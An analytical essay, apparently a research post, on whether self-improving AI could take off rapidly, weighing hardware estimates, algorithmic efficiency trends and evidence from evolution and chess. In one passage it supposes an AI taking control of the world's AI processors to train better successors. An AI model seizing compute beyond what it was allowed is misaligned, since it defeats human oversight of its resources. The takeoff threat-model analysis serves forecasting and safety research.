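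Yudkowsky attributed the stall to EURISKO's lack of the kind of insight that lets a person skip most of the possibilities in a search. EURISKO had more complete access to its own workings than a human has, but it changed them either blindly or by following simple rules. Lenat gave a more specific explanation based on his earlier program, AM, which had made discoveries in mathematics by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. This worked because short Lisp expressions often happen to define interesting mathematical ideas. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its alterations stopped producing anything useful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, add that AM seemed unable to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

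Random changes worked even less well on heuristics, since many were sixty lines or longer. Over several years Lenat split them into labelled parts that averaged three lines, and changes to them were often meaningful again. New subjects needed new kinds of part, and EURISKO created about one for every seven heuristics it found. But people still had to supply most of the concepts for each subject. LessWrong's article on EURISKO gives this as Lenat's reason for starting Cyc, which he hoped would provide the missing general knowledge.

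Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a more exact fault in AM. A discovery program can keep making discoveries only if the process that forms new concepts can also work on them. One of AM's rules broke this cycle. It detected that many lists have the same length, and produced a standard list to stand for each length. Lenat named these standard lists "numbers", and they led AM to addition and multiplication. But the rule could analyse only a few kinds of relation that its programmer had built in, and it never made another discovery because the numbers it produced had no structure that it could work on.

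Hardware is not the cause in any of these explanations, although EURISKO's computer was extremely slow by modern standards. More capacity would have helped somewhat. Lenat reported that when EURISKO designed microchip components, about one candidate in 500 was interesting, and remarked that one in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s. A machine two million times faster could search that harder space in the same time. But Haase points out that the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with each cycle of combining new concepts. If every cycle makes the space ten times larger, a machine a million times faster can complete only six more cycles, so to keep going the program must get better at ignoring most of the space.

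*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) pointed out a large weakness in the evidence about EURISKO: nobody had reproduced Lenat's results. A few months after Lenat died in August 2023, White_Flame described in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how the lost code had turned up in a public archive. seveno4 has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on modern computers. Anyone can now check where the program stalls and how much further it gets with more computing time.

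### The handheld console

One can also make the capacity objection by comparing a superintelligence to a handheld games console. The comparison supports three quite different arguments.

The simplest form of the argument is that a game console calculates far faster than any person but has never redesigned itself, so fast calculation does not lead to self-improvement. This is correct, but it adds nothing to the example of the payroll program. The console runs games, and more speed will not turn a game into a program that designs AI. A test of whether capacity contributes to self-improvement would have to give the same program different amounts of computing capacity, as people did with chess and Go.

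The comparison can also be used as a reductio ad absurdum of the claim that universality makes minds equal. A console and the computer that runs a superintelligence are both universal computers, so the claim would imply that the console is the superintelligence's equal, which is absurd. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) uses almost the same argument against the physicist David Deutsch. It likens his view that all people are equally intelligent to the claim that all universal computers are equally capable, which is false because computers differ in speed and memory.

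This argument is sound against anyone who reasons directly from universal computation to equal minds. A universal computer can run any program only if it has enough time and memory. If the superintelligence's program does not fit in the console's memory, the console cannot run it. With enough added storage, it could, but a console a billion times slower than the superintelligence's own computer would take about 32 years to compute each second of thought. The argument does not show that a program for superintelligence exists, or that a machine could reach it by improving itself. It also does not establish whether Deutsch actually reasons from universal computation to equal minds.

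Finally, a defender of FOOM can reply that the console is too small and runs the wrong software, so its failure to improve itself is no evidence about a large learning system. This is also correct, because a machine that lacks both the capacity and the software can't show what happens when both are present. But the reply covers only consoles and similar machines. If data centres running learning systems that can write programs kept failing to speed up their own development, that would count against FOOM.

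The console's software is enough to explain why it doesn't improve itself, since a data centre running the same games would never improve itself either. Whether a console with ideal software could improve itself depends on how much hardware that software needs, which has to be estimated separately.

### The program as the crux

People who expect FOOM generally accept that computing capacity alone is not enough for a machine to improve itself. Yudkowsky himself used the compiler and EURISKO to show what an AI would need besides the ability to work on itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he expects that an AI will at some point in its development become able to improve itself, and that its abilities will then rise rapidly until they come close to the limits of its current hardware. In this picture, whether the process starts depends on the program, and the hardware limits how far it gets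 before somebody has to build more.

A commenter there objected that an AI which can improve itself will not necessarily keep improving itself. The compiler is an example. Yudkowsky answered in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2008) that if a process can make significant progress on other processes and somebody turns it on itself, it should either level off or go FOOM. He thought something that looks like steady human progress was very unlikely. The compiler equation gives this some support, because *s* is small for most values of *k* below 1 and has no limit when *k* is above 1. But the equation treats *k* as a constant. If *k* starts high and falls as the easy improvements run out, the gains could be large and still end.

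The hypothesis is also harder to test if self-improvement depends mainly on the program, because nobody can describe the program in advance. Yudkowsky said that EURISKO lacked insight, and one commenter on *Recursion, Magic* asked what evidence there was that insight applies to creating intelligence at all. Another predicted that every insight would eventually run out, as EURISKO's heuristics had.

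The best answer to the first commenter is that human researchers have made progress in AI, so their brains already run some program that can do AI research. This shows that the right kind of program is possible, but it does not answer the second commenter, because it does not show how far such a program could improve itself. Yudkowsky also argued that a mind more intelligent than ours would find improvements we cannot imagine, a factor he called "magic". This may be true, but one could say the same of any proposed explosion, so it is not evidence for this one.

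### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch also thinks the program is what matters, but he concludes that AI will be much less of a break with the past. He thinks the ability that counts is creativity, by which he means the ability to create new explanations. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he guesses that "every AI is a person: a general-purpose explainer". By "AI" he means a machine that thinks in the full sense Alan Turing had in mind, so a program with only special-purpose abilities does not qualify.

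The blog Deep Dish sets out the reasoning. A mind explains something by making a conjecture, criticising it, and repeating the process. Deutsch holds that a mind either has this ability in full or lacks it, and that people are the only animals that have it. On this view, a mind that can explain anything new can in principle explain everything that has an explanation, so there can be no higher kind of mind whose ideas people could never understand.

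Christian Transhumanism's *Humans As Universal Turing Machines* summarises Deutsch as saying that every brain can model any physical process, including those in other brains, so brains differ only in processing power and storage. People have been adding to both since they invented numbers and writing. According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, Deutsch attributes differences in people's abilities to what they know. On this view, an AI would be one more person, possibly a fast and well-informed one. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes his remark that there is no reason to single out AI, because "we already have billions of humans".

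A console running games does not refute Deutsch's claim of equality, because the console creates no explanations and the claim therefore does not cover it. alanf, who defends Deutsch on LessWrong, points out that being a universal computer is not the same as being a universal explainer. Deutsch himself allows that there might be further levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, which he would have no reason to do if every universal computer were an explainer.

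Two parts of Deutsch's view fit FOOM quite well. First, if the ability to explain is all or nothing, a single change to a program could produce it, and the jump might be sudden. Second, Deutsch thinks knowledge can grow without limit. He rules out only a further jump to minds of a higher kind, and an AI could get far ahead of everyone else without one.

The weak point of his view is the phrase "in principle". Deutsch's essay *Creative Blocks* argues that nobody yet understands how to program creativity. In a discussion of the essay, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a commenter replied that a program could generate hypotheses at random, which would work in principle but might be very inefficient. Combined with a good method of criticism, such a program could eventually reach any explanation that a physicist could, but it would still be useless. The physicist's advantage would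 come from making better guesses, not from a faster brain or a larger memory.

Deutsch could reply that knowing how to guess well is a kind of knowledge. But if knowledge includes better ways of thinking, an AI that acquired it would also get better at acquiring more, which is what Lenat wanted from EURISKO. Differences "only in knowledge" might then be as large as anything people mean by superintelligence.

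### Hall on unlimited learning

Hall asks a similar question about learning. He asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls "universality", at which a program can improve itself without limit, and whether humans have reached it. He separates this from the question of whether people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, since they might do so without either being able to go further. He also separates it from speed, since greater speed alone does not raise the limit on what a machine can learn.

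Hall's case against universality starts with chimpanzees, which learn a great deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Humans learn fastest in childhood and then slow down, and none has shown runaway self-improvement. AI programs have also hit a limit, and Hall sees the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs through random variation and selection. His theoretical argument is that a learning system needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some conclusions over others before seeing all the evidence. A stronger bias makes learning faster but restricts what the system can learn, so any system fast enough to be useful might have to be limited.

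On the other side, Hall cites a mathematical result by Solomonoff, whose method of prediction can find any regularity in any sequence of symbols. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but there seems to be no barrier to ever better approximations. Hall answers the argument from past failures by pointing out that self-reproduction is possible, since living cells do it all the time, even though no factory that people have built can do it. Evolution is a further example, because it searches for improvements much as AM did. If it had followed the same pattern as AM, it would have stopped at single-celled life. It did not, so there must be some way to keep a search manageable as its products become more complicated.

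Hall compares modern humans with Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than ours but whose technology stayed almost the same for 100,000 years. Hall concludes that modern humans must have had a general learning ability that Neanderthals lacked. This fits the idea that a machine's program matters more than its computing capacity, but it is weak evidence because nobody can examine a Neanderthal's mind, and differences in population size or language may explain the gap in technology.

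Hall finds an argument about the scientific community most persuasive. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may get stuck in a mistaken theory, but science as a whole outlives its members and can replace its theories. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them. He therefore concludes that unlimited learning is possible, and that machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively". This is nearly the same position as Deutsch's, though Hall argues for it differently.

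His argument supports less than he claims. Nobody has found a limit to science, but science is only a few centuries old, so it may have a limit it hasn't reached yet. Scientists have also accumulated knowledge and built better instruments without becoming more intelligent. A process with no upper bound may still be slow, as science has often been.

Hall expected self-improvement to be slow. He thought that the average person might fall just short of universality, and that a fast AI with an IQ of 100 might get a lot of work done without ever improving itself. He thought feedback could take off only after there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. In 2007 he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. This was a poor guess, since programming was among the first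 professional skills that language models acquired. The mistake weakens his case for a slow takeoff, but his point about needing a community of researchers does not depend on it.

### How much speed and memory matter

Even if Deutsch and Hall are right that minds differ only in degree, the differences could be very large. Hall calculated what a human-level AI could do if its hardware became a thousand times faster over ten years while its program stayed the same. It could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes and write a well-researched book in two or three hours. It would complete a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He admitted that it is hard to regard such a mind as no more powerful than a human one.

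*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* answers Deutsch's remark about billions of humans by adding that AIs, besides thinking fast, can be copied and can coordinate on a single goal. Most of those people do not work on AI. A thousand copies of an AI researcher, each thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking as a million human researchers.

One reply is that people already have computers. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* prints an argument between Vaden and Ben Chugg of the podcast Increments. Vaden claimed that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, and that the step from there to an AI is negligible. His example was the question of why humans sleep, which nobody has fully answered. An AI could produce hypotheses very quickly, but to test them it would still have to recruit volunteers and build equipment, which would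 take it as long as anyone else.

Chugg agreed that experiments would be the final bottleneck but thought Vaden was wrong about laptops. He argued that people still do most creative thinking in their heads, and that a computer does little to speed it up. He asked Vaden to imagine a second Earth where everyone's brain was made of silicon and ran much faster. Chugg thought the two societies would soon be very different, and Vaden agreed. The blog's author, who accepts Deutsch's central idea and considers superintelligence an incoherent concept, sided with Chugg, arguing that an AI that had read every book could spend a long time thinking productively before it needed another experiment.

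Simple arithmetic supports both men. Suppose human thought takes up a tenth of a research project's time and computers make everything else instantaneous. The project then goes ten times faster, and better computers cannot speed it up further while people do the thinking. An AI that thought instantly would remove this limit. But if experiments take up a tenth of the original time and cannot be hurried, the AI cannot make the project more than ten times faster either.

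The advantage therefore varies by field. Sleep researchers have to wait for people to sleep, whereas AI experiments mostly run on computers and are limited by computing capacity instead. Capacity cannot make a machine start improving itself, but once a suitable program exists, it may well determine how fast the machine improves.

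## How much hardware would a self-improving AI need?

Estimates of the computing needed to run a human-level AI range from a home computer made in 1995 to thousands of modern graphics cards. Producing such a program would probably take far more computing than running it, and an AI that improved itself by training successors would need enough for both.

### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain gives an upper bound on the hardware needed, because it is a physical machine that already runs a human-level mind. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes used the brain to estimate what an AI would need to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run such an AI at human speed. This assumes that people have known how to build the AI for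 about three years and have spent that time making it more efficient.

Byrnes started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who counted the signals that cross the brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Byrnes estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which together carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations for each signal. Byrnes thought one was enough, since a synapse may do little more than simple logic. The total is then at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, and an RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10¹³.

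Byrnes considers even this figure too high, because imitating every signal would be a wasteful way to run the brain's algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can get the same answer far more slowly by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo games console ran at about 3 megahertz, and in the 1990s a 25-megahertz PC could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz PC. Byrnes guesses that programming the brain's algorithm directly would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100, though he says he offers no justification for the number.

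Memory is a less certain part of the estimate. If each synapse stores about a byte, a brain holds 100 terabytes, far more than any gaming PC. Byrnes estimated 10 gigabytes. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge that a language model has, that this knowledge compresses to about 10¹⁰ bits, and that the rest of the cortex stores information at a similar density. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same total. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

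In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. That much would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, and the card could read all of it only ten times a second. He kept his 75% estimate anyway. People seem not to use most of their memories while they think, so a program might rarely need to read everything, but it would still have to store everything somewhere.

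Byrnes's main worry about his estimate was that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and use more hardware to compensate. Forecasters on Metaculus expected something like this. Their median estimate for a human-level AI five years after the first one was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, equivalent to about 3,600 RTX 4090s. However, their test of human parity was much easier than Byrnes's, and he suspected that many of them were imagining a bigger version of existing language models.

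### How much slack is in the software

Yudkowsky's estimate is far lower. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him what better algorithms could achieve on existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-equivalent mind onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might manage it on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Such a computer performed very roughly 10⁸ operations a second, a millionth of Byrnes's upper bound.

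Byrnes knew of no written argument for these claims. He doubts the claim about the 286, which can use at most 16 megabytes of memory. That seems too little to hold what a person knows, and the chip is too slow to compensate by working things out again each time they are needed. It could not keep up with even a few operations on every pixel of a live video.

Yudkowsky has argued more generally that brains are inefficient. He estimates that they use about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for the same computation, and argues that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. He adds that a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while neurons can perform about a hundred, and that some tasks take much less computation when done in sequence.

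The engineer Jacob Cannell disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He thinks the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where a design cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, a millionfold energy saving would leave about one electronvolt per operation. Cannell considers that too little in practice for a reliable computer that erases information as it works, as ordinary computers do. Reversible computers could in theory use less, but he expects them to be larger, slower or more fragile. He also thinks sequential speed matters little, because a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes almost all of them if it does one thing at a time.

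Cannell's energy argument is about hardware and does not establish how many operations intelligence requires. A brain could use the least possible energy for each operation and still perform a million times as many operations as a better program would need.

Cannell bases his argument about software on the history of evolution and computing. Circuits for intelligence evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and separate lineages reached similar solutions. AI researchers arrived at the same general solution, neural networks. Cannell concludes that a radically better design for today's chips is unlikely to exist. He also points out that video game programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of hardware, and that no programmer, however clever, will run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600.

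The Atari example shows that software can make up for only so much missing hardware. But game programmers know what picture they want on the screen, whereas nobody knows what the most efficient mind would look like, so AI could be much further from its limit than Atari games were. Evolution was also limited to designs that living cells can build.

Chess is a counterexample to the idea that brains are always efficient. Christiano said in 2018 that a program can beat any human at chess with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes roughly checked this, putting a network of the AlphaZero type at under 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Cannell replies that board games are such simple worlds that a large brain is mostly wasted on them. Christiano accepts that science makes better use of a brain than chess does, but thinks nobody knows how much better.

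The estimates of running speed compare as follows:

| Estimate | What it assumes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The best program people could write in centuries | about 10⁸ |
| Byrnes | A program refined for about three years | at most 10¹⁴ |
| Cannell | A match for the brain on graphics processors | about 10¹⁶ |
| Metaculus median | Five years after the first such AI | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

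The highest estimate is three billion times the lowest, partly because the estimates describe programs at different stages. The first human-level AI could need a data centre even if its distant successor could run on a 1995 PC. Cannell and Byrnes start from nearly the same count of signals, but Cannell multiplies it by about 100 because a brain uses only its active connections, while a graphics processor usually calculates all of them. He also estimates the brain's memory at about 10 terabytes, a thousand times Byrnes's original figure.

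A self-improving AI would start with a program that is worse than the best possible one, so high estimates of the hardware needed matter more for whether a takeoff can start on a given machine. Low estimates matter more for how far the takeoff could go before it needed a bigger machine.

### Hardware overhang

If a human-level AI needs little computing, the world already has a large hardware overhang. When GPT-4 was among the largest models, Cannell estimated that there were fewer than a million high-end graphics processors suitable for AI, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A million of them could run ten million human-speed minds if each mind needed Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ operations a second, but only about 3,300 at the Metaculus estimate.

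An overhang could make a takeoff sudden even if the AI never improved itself. Suppose a small team found the right program while working on one computer. Anyone with a copy could then run it unchanged on machines that already existed, and its output could rise from that of one researcher to that of a million as fast as people could get access to the machines.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that building advanced AI sooner might lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be less spare hardware for it to use. Byrnes thinks the argument came too late, because the world already had more than enough chips.

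If the first human-level AI could only just run on the world's largest cluster, there would be no overhang at first. People would see it coming, and its owners would have to build more hardware or make the program more efficient before they could run many copies. Byrnes answers that researchers run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the crucial algorithm first. Spare capacity is also hard to collect quickly. Cannell guessed that only about a tenth of the high-end processors were available to rent at any time, and that renting all of them would cost over a million dollars an hour.

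He also estimated how fast an AI could train better versions of itself if it somehow took control of all million graphics processors, which together perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations by multiplying the brain's speed by about 32 years of learning and adjusting for the processors' slower memory. He assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times as many operations. If human level takes 10²⁶, the first level above it takes ten days to train and the second takes a hundred. If human level takes only 10²⁴, the first two levels together take little more than a day, and the third takes ten days.

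On these assumptions, the process slows down unless each new AI also finds a way to train the next with less computation. Cannell's figures for the world's hardware are also out of date. Our World in Data estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. All the processors in Cannell's calculation would have needed more than nine days to train that one model.

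### A brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a scenario he calls "brain in a box in a basement", which combines a sudden discovery with a low hardware requirement. He expects the new, brain-like AI to need only one gaming graphics card, both to run and to learn everything from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation language models used in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build it, most of them without owning a data centre.

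No existing method comes close to this. An RTX 4090 running at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so it would need about 38,000 years to perform 10²⁶. The scenario therefore depends on a learning algorithm that needs tens of thousands of times less computation than those used to train today's largest models.

Byrnes takes human childhood as evidence that an AI could be trained with little computation. Raising a person for twenty years uses about twenty times as much computation as a year of that person's adult work. The analyst Holden Karnofsky has suggested that for language models, training takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use. But a graphics card that ran a mind at human speed would also take twenty years to raise it. To finish in one year, the card would have to run the mind twenty times faster, so the mind could use at most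 about 4 × 10¹² operations a second. Byrnes's upper bound for what a mind needs is above that limit, but he thinks the bound is about a hundred times too high, and a figure that much lower would be within the limit.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The genome is too small to contain detailed instructions for farming, computers or rockets, yet people invented all of them with essentially the same brain. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that does what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that a working version would become superintelligent after a few more person-years of research, since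 nobody has built one.

One objection is that an industry with so much money at stake would already have found such an algorithm. Byrnes replies that valuable ideas sometimes go undiscovered for a long time for no obvious reason, as wheels on suitcases did. He expects people to find the algorithm, with language models helping only in the way that Google and programming libraries do. If AI systems do much of the search, the companies with the most hardware are more likely to find it than someone with little hardware.

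Byrnes says it would matter little to him who found it, because he is concerned with what happens next. But it does matter for FOOM, because a company that already ran millions of capable AIs would have a smaller jump to make, and its competitors might be close behind.

### Language models on games consoles

Hobbyists have shown that old consoles can run some modern AI. Bild's *Getting Out of the Game* describes how a programmer called nocoffei ran a language model on a Nintendo Switch. The console's Nvidia chip was about ten years old, and nocoffei spent a weekend adapting current software to it. The model produced about four tokens (words or parts of words) a second. gentic.news' *Google's Gemma 4B Model Runs on Nintendo Switch at 1.5 Tokens/Second* (2026) reports that another developer later ran a model with four billion weights on a Switch.

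Maddie Dreese went much further in 2026 and ran a language model on an unmodified Game Boy Color, a handheld console from 1998. Tokenfeed reports that she used an AI coding assistant for much of the work. The Game Boy has only 32 kilobytes of main memory, so the cartridge holds the weights in its permanent storage and the model's intermediate results for the text so far in its own memory. The processor can't handle fractions directly, so Dreese converted the weights to small whole numbers. The model runs extremely slowly, and its output is gibberish.

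The model has only 260,000 weights, and its output isn't very coherent on a modern computer either. Its creator, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows an example on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In it, a boy called Timmy loves to eat sandwiches, his friend "took him a down", and he takes "a deep breath on a spoon". Karpathy was surprised that such a small model did even this well.

These projects show that a new program can give an old machine an ability its designers never imagined, but not that the machine could have produced the program. Karpathy trained the weights on other hardware, and the Game Boy only uses them.

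A Game Boy Color runs at about 8 megahertz, and its simplest instructions take four clock cycles, so it can execute about 2 million of them a second. At that rate, the 10²⁶ operations for training a capable model would take 5 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 1.6 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Actual training would take even longer, because each multiplication needs many instructions. The Switch's graphics chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹¹ operations a second and would need about 8 million years.

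Whether a Nintendo Switch with ideal software could become a self-improving AI depends on whose estimate is right. If a 1995 PC would be enough, as Yudkowsky suggests, the Switch is thousands of times faster than it needs to be. At Byrnes's upper bound, it would think roughly 250 times slower than a person, and its 4 gigabytes of memory would be too small. At Cannell's figure, it would think 25,000 times slower than a person.

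### How fast the requirement is falling

Researchers can measure how quickly the computation needed to train an AI is falling, but not how far it could eventually fall. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, as a fixed target. By 2019, developers could train a network to match it with 44 times less computation. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, while hardware had improved about elevenfold over the same seven years. Ngo put this finding to Yudkowsky.

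For language models the rate is probably higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year, compared with 1.3-fold a year for the computing that a dollar buys. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found about sixfold. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that

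*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

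exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on *k*. The yearly gain is about fourfold based on one family of Meta models and twentyfold based on another, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The central estimate, a sixfold gain, is very uncertain.

After about six years at that rate, one RTX 4090 could do in a year what had been a training run of 10²⁶ operations. With a threefold improvement each year, it would take nearly ten years to reach that point. Ordinary progress could therefore reduce the hardware needed to Byrnes's gaming card without a new kind of AI, if the trend lasted that long and the methods still worked on such small machines.

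Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, which is less than a doubling each year.

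Part of the reason may be that many improvements help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might make training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times more efficient at 10²⁵. The formula Ho and colleagues used can't represent this effect because it keeps *k* fixed, which they name as its most important shortcoming. An AI confined to one graphics card would get little from such improvements and might never discover them.

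Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

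Some of the improvement comes from those later stages, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

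These figures fit parts of both sides' views. Cannell expected human-level AI to take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and models trained within that range are now among the best in the world. If he is right, some companies already have enough hardware and lack only the right program. But a sixfold gain every year suggests that today's methods still contain a lot of waste, as Yudkowsky would expect. At that rate a tenfold gain takes about 15 months, which is much slower than the sudden jump of several orders of magnitude that Cannell thinks unlikely. People did most of the research behind the measured rate. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects capabilities to grow faster as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs stay about the same size.

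Hardware still matters. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that show researchers which methods work. An AI trying to improve itself on a single graphics card could run almost none of those experiments.

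## What the historical record says about returns to intelligence

An AI that took over AI research would have to keep finding improvements, and whether it could do so depends on how much extra thinking helps. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and lists past cases that bear on it, mainly the growth of the human brain, the progress of chess programs and the research behind faster chips.

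The most pessimistic possibility he considers is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose each doubling of the work put into improving a mind adds only one unit of ability, so 1,024 units of work produce 10 units of ability. If the mind adds those 10 units to the work, its ability rises only to 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing. If thinking usually has returns like these, FOOM is very unlikely.

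### The growth of the human brain

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution counts against the idea that self-improvement would fizzle out. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, a more ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

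He attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms in the brain, since evolution can enlarge an organ quite quickly when size alone is enough. Brain size is still evidence about returns to intelligence. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. When its algorithms improved, evolution could have kept ability constant, shrunk the brain and used the energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Brains grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it required.

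Population genetics also limits how far returns can have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, and if it does, this takes about

2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

In a population of 100,000, a mutation that gives a 3% reproductive advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes an average of 768 generations if it does. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped.

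The formula measures reproductive success rather than intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as human ancestors relied more on their brains to compete, so later gains may have taken more selection than the dates suggest. The record is good evidence that gains in intelligence up to the human level did not always require exponentially more hardware, but it contains no examples above that level.

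The human jump may also have been a one-time gain. People reached the Moon using knowledge that millions of others had accumulated, which chimpanzees cannot do. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had once found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling. He changed his mind because a sharp cultural shift caused part of the jump, and he does not expect one when people train AIs. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each generation of animals learns over billions of steps, then dies and loses all of it. Culture let humans keep much of what they learned. AI developers can already save what a model has learned, so AI does not have a comparable loss to overcome.

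Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He suggested that humans might be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge, because they cannot copy a skill directly between brains or make a thousand copies of Einstein. But he allowed that the step from no sharing to a little might be worth far more than the step from a little to perfect sharing. He did not think anyone could tell from the raw growth record which possibility is right.

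### Chess programs

Chess provides much better data, because people have kept scores for decades. A program that looks further ahead plays better, but the number of positions it must consider multiplies with every move. If each player always has ten options, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing they used grew about a hundred-millionfold. It measures their strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Each tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For Go programs, the gain was 246 points per tenfold increase. In weather forecasting, the error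 in temperatures predicted three days ahead fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase. In all three fields, exponentially more computing produced roughly linear gains.

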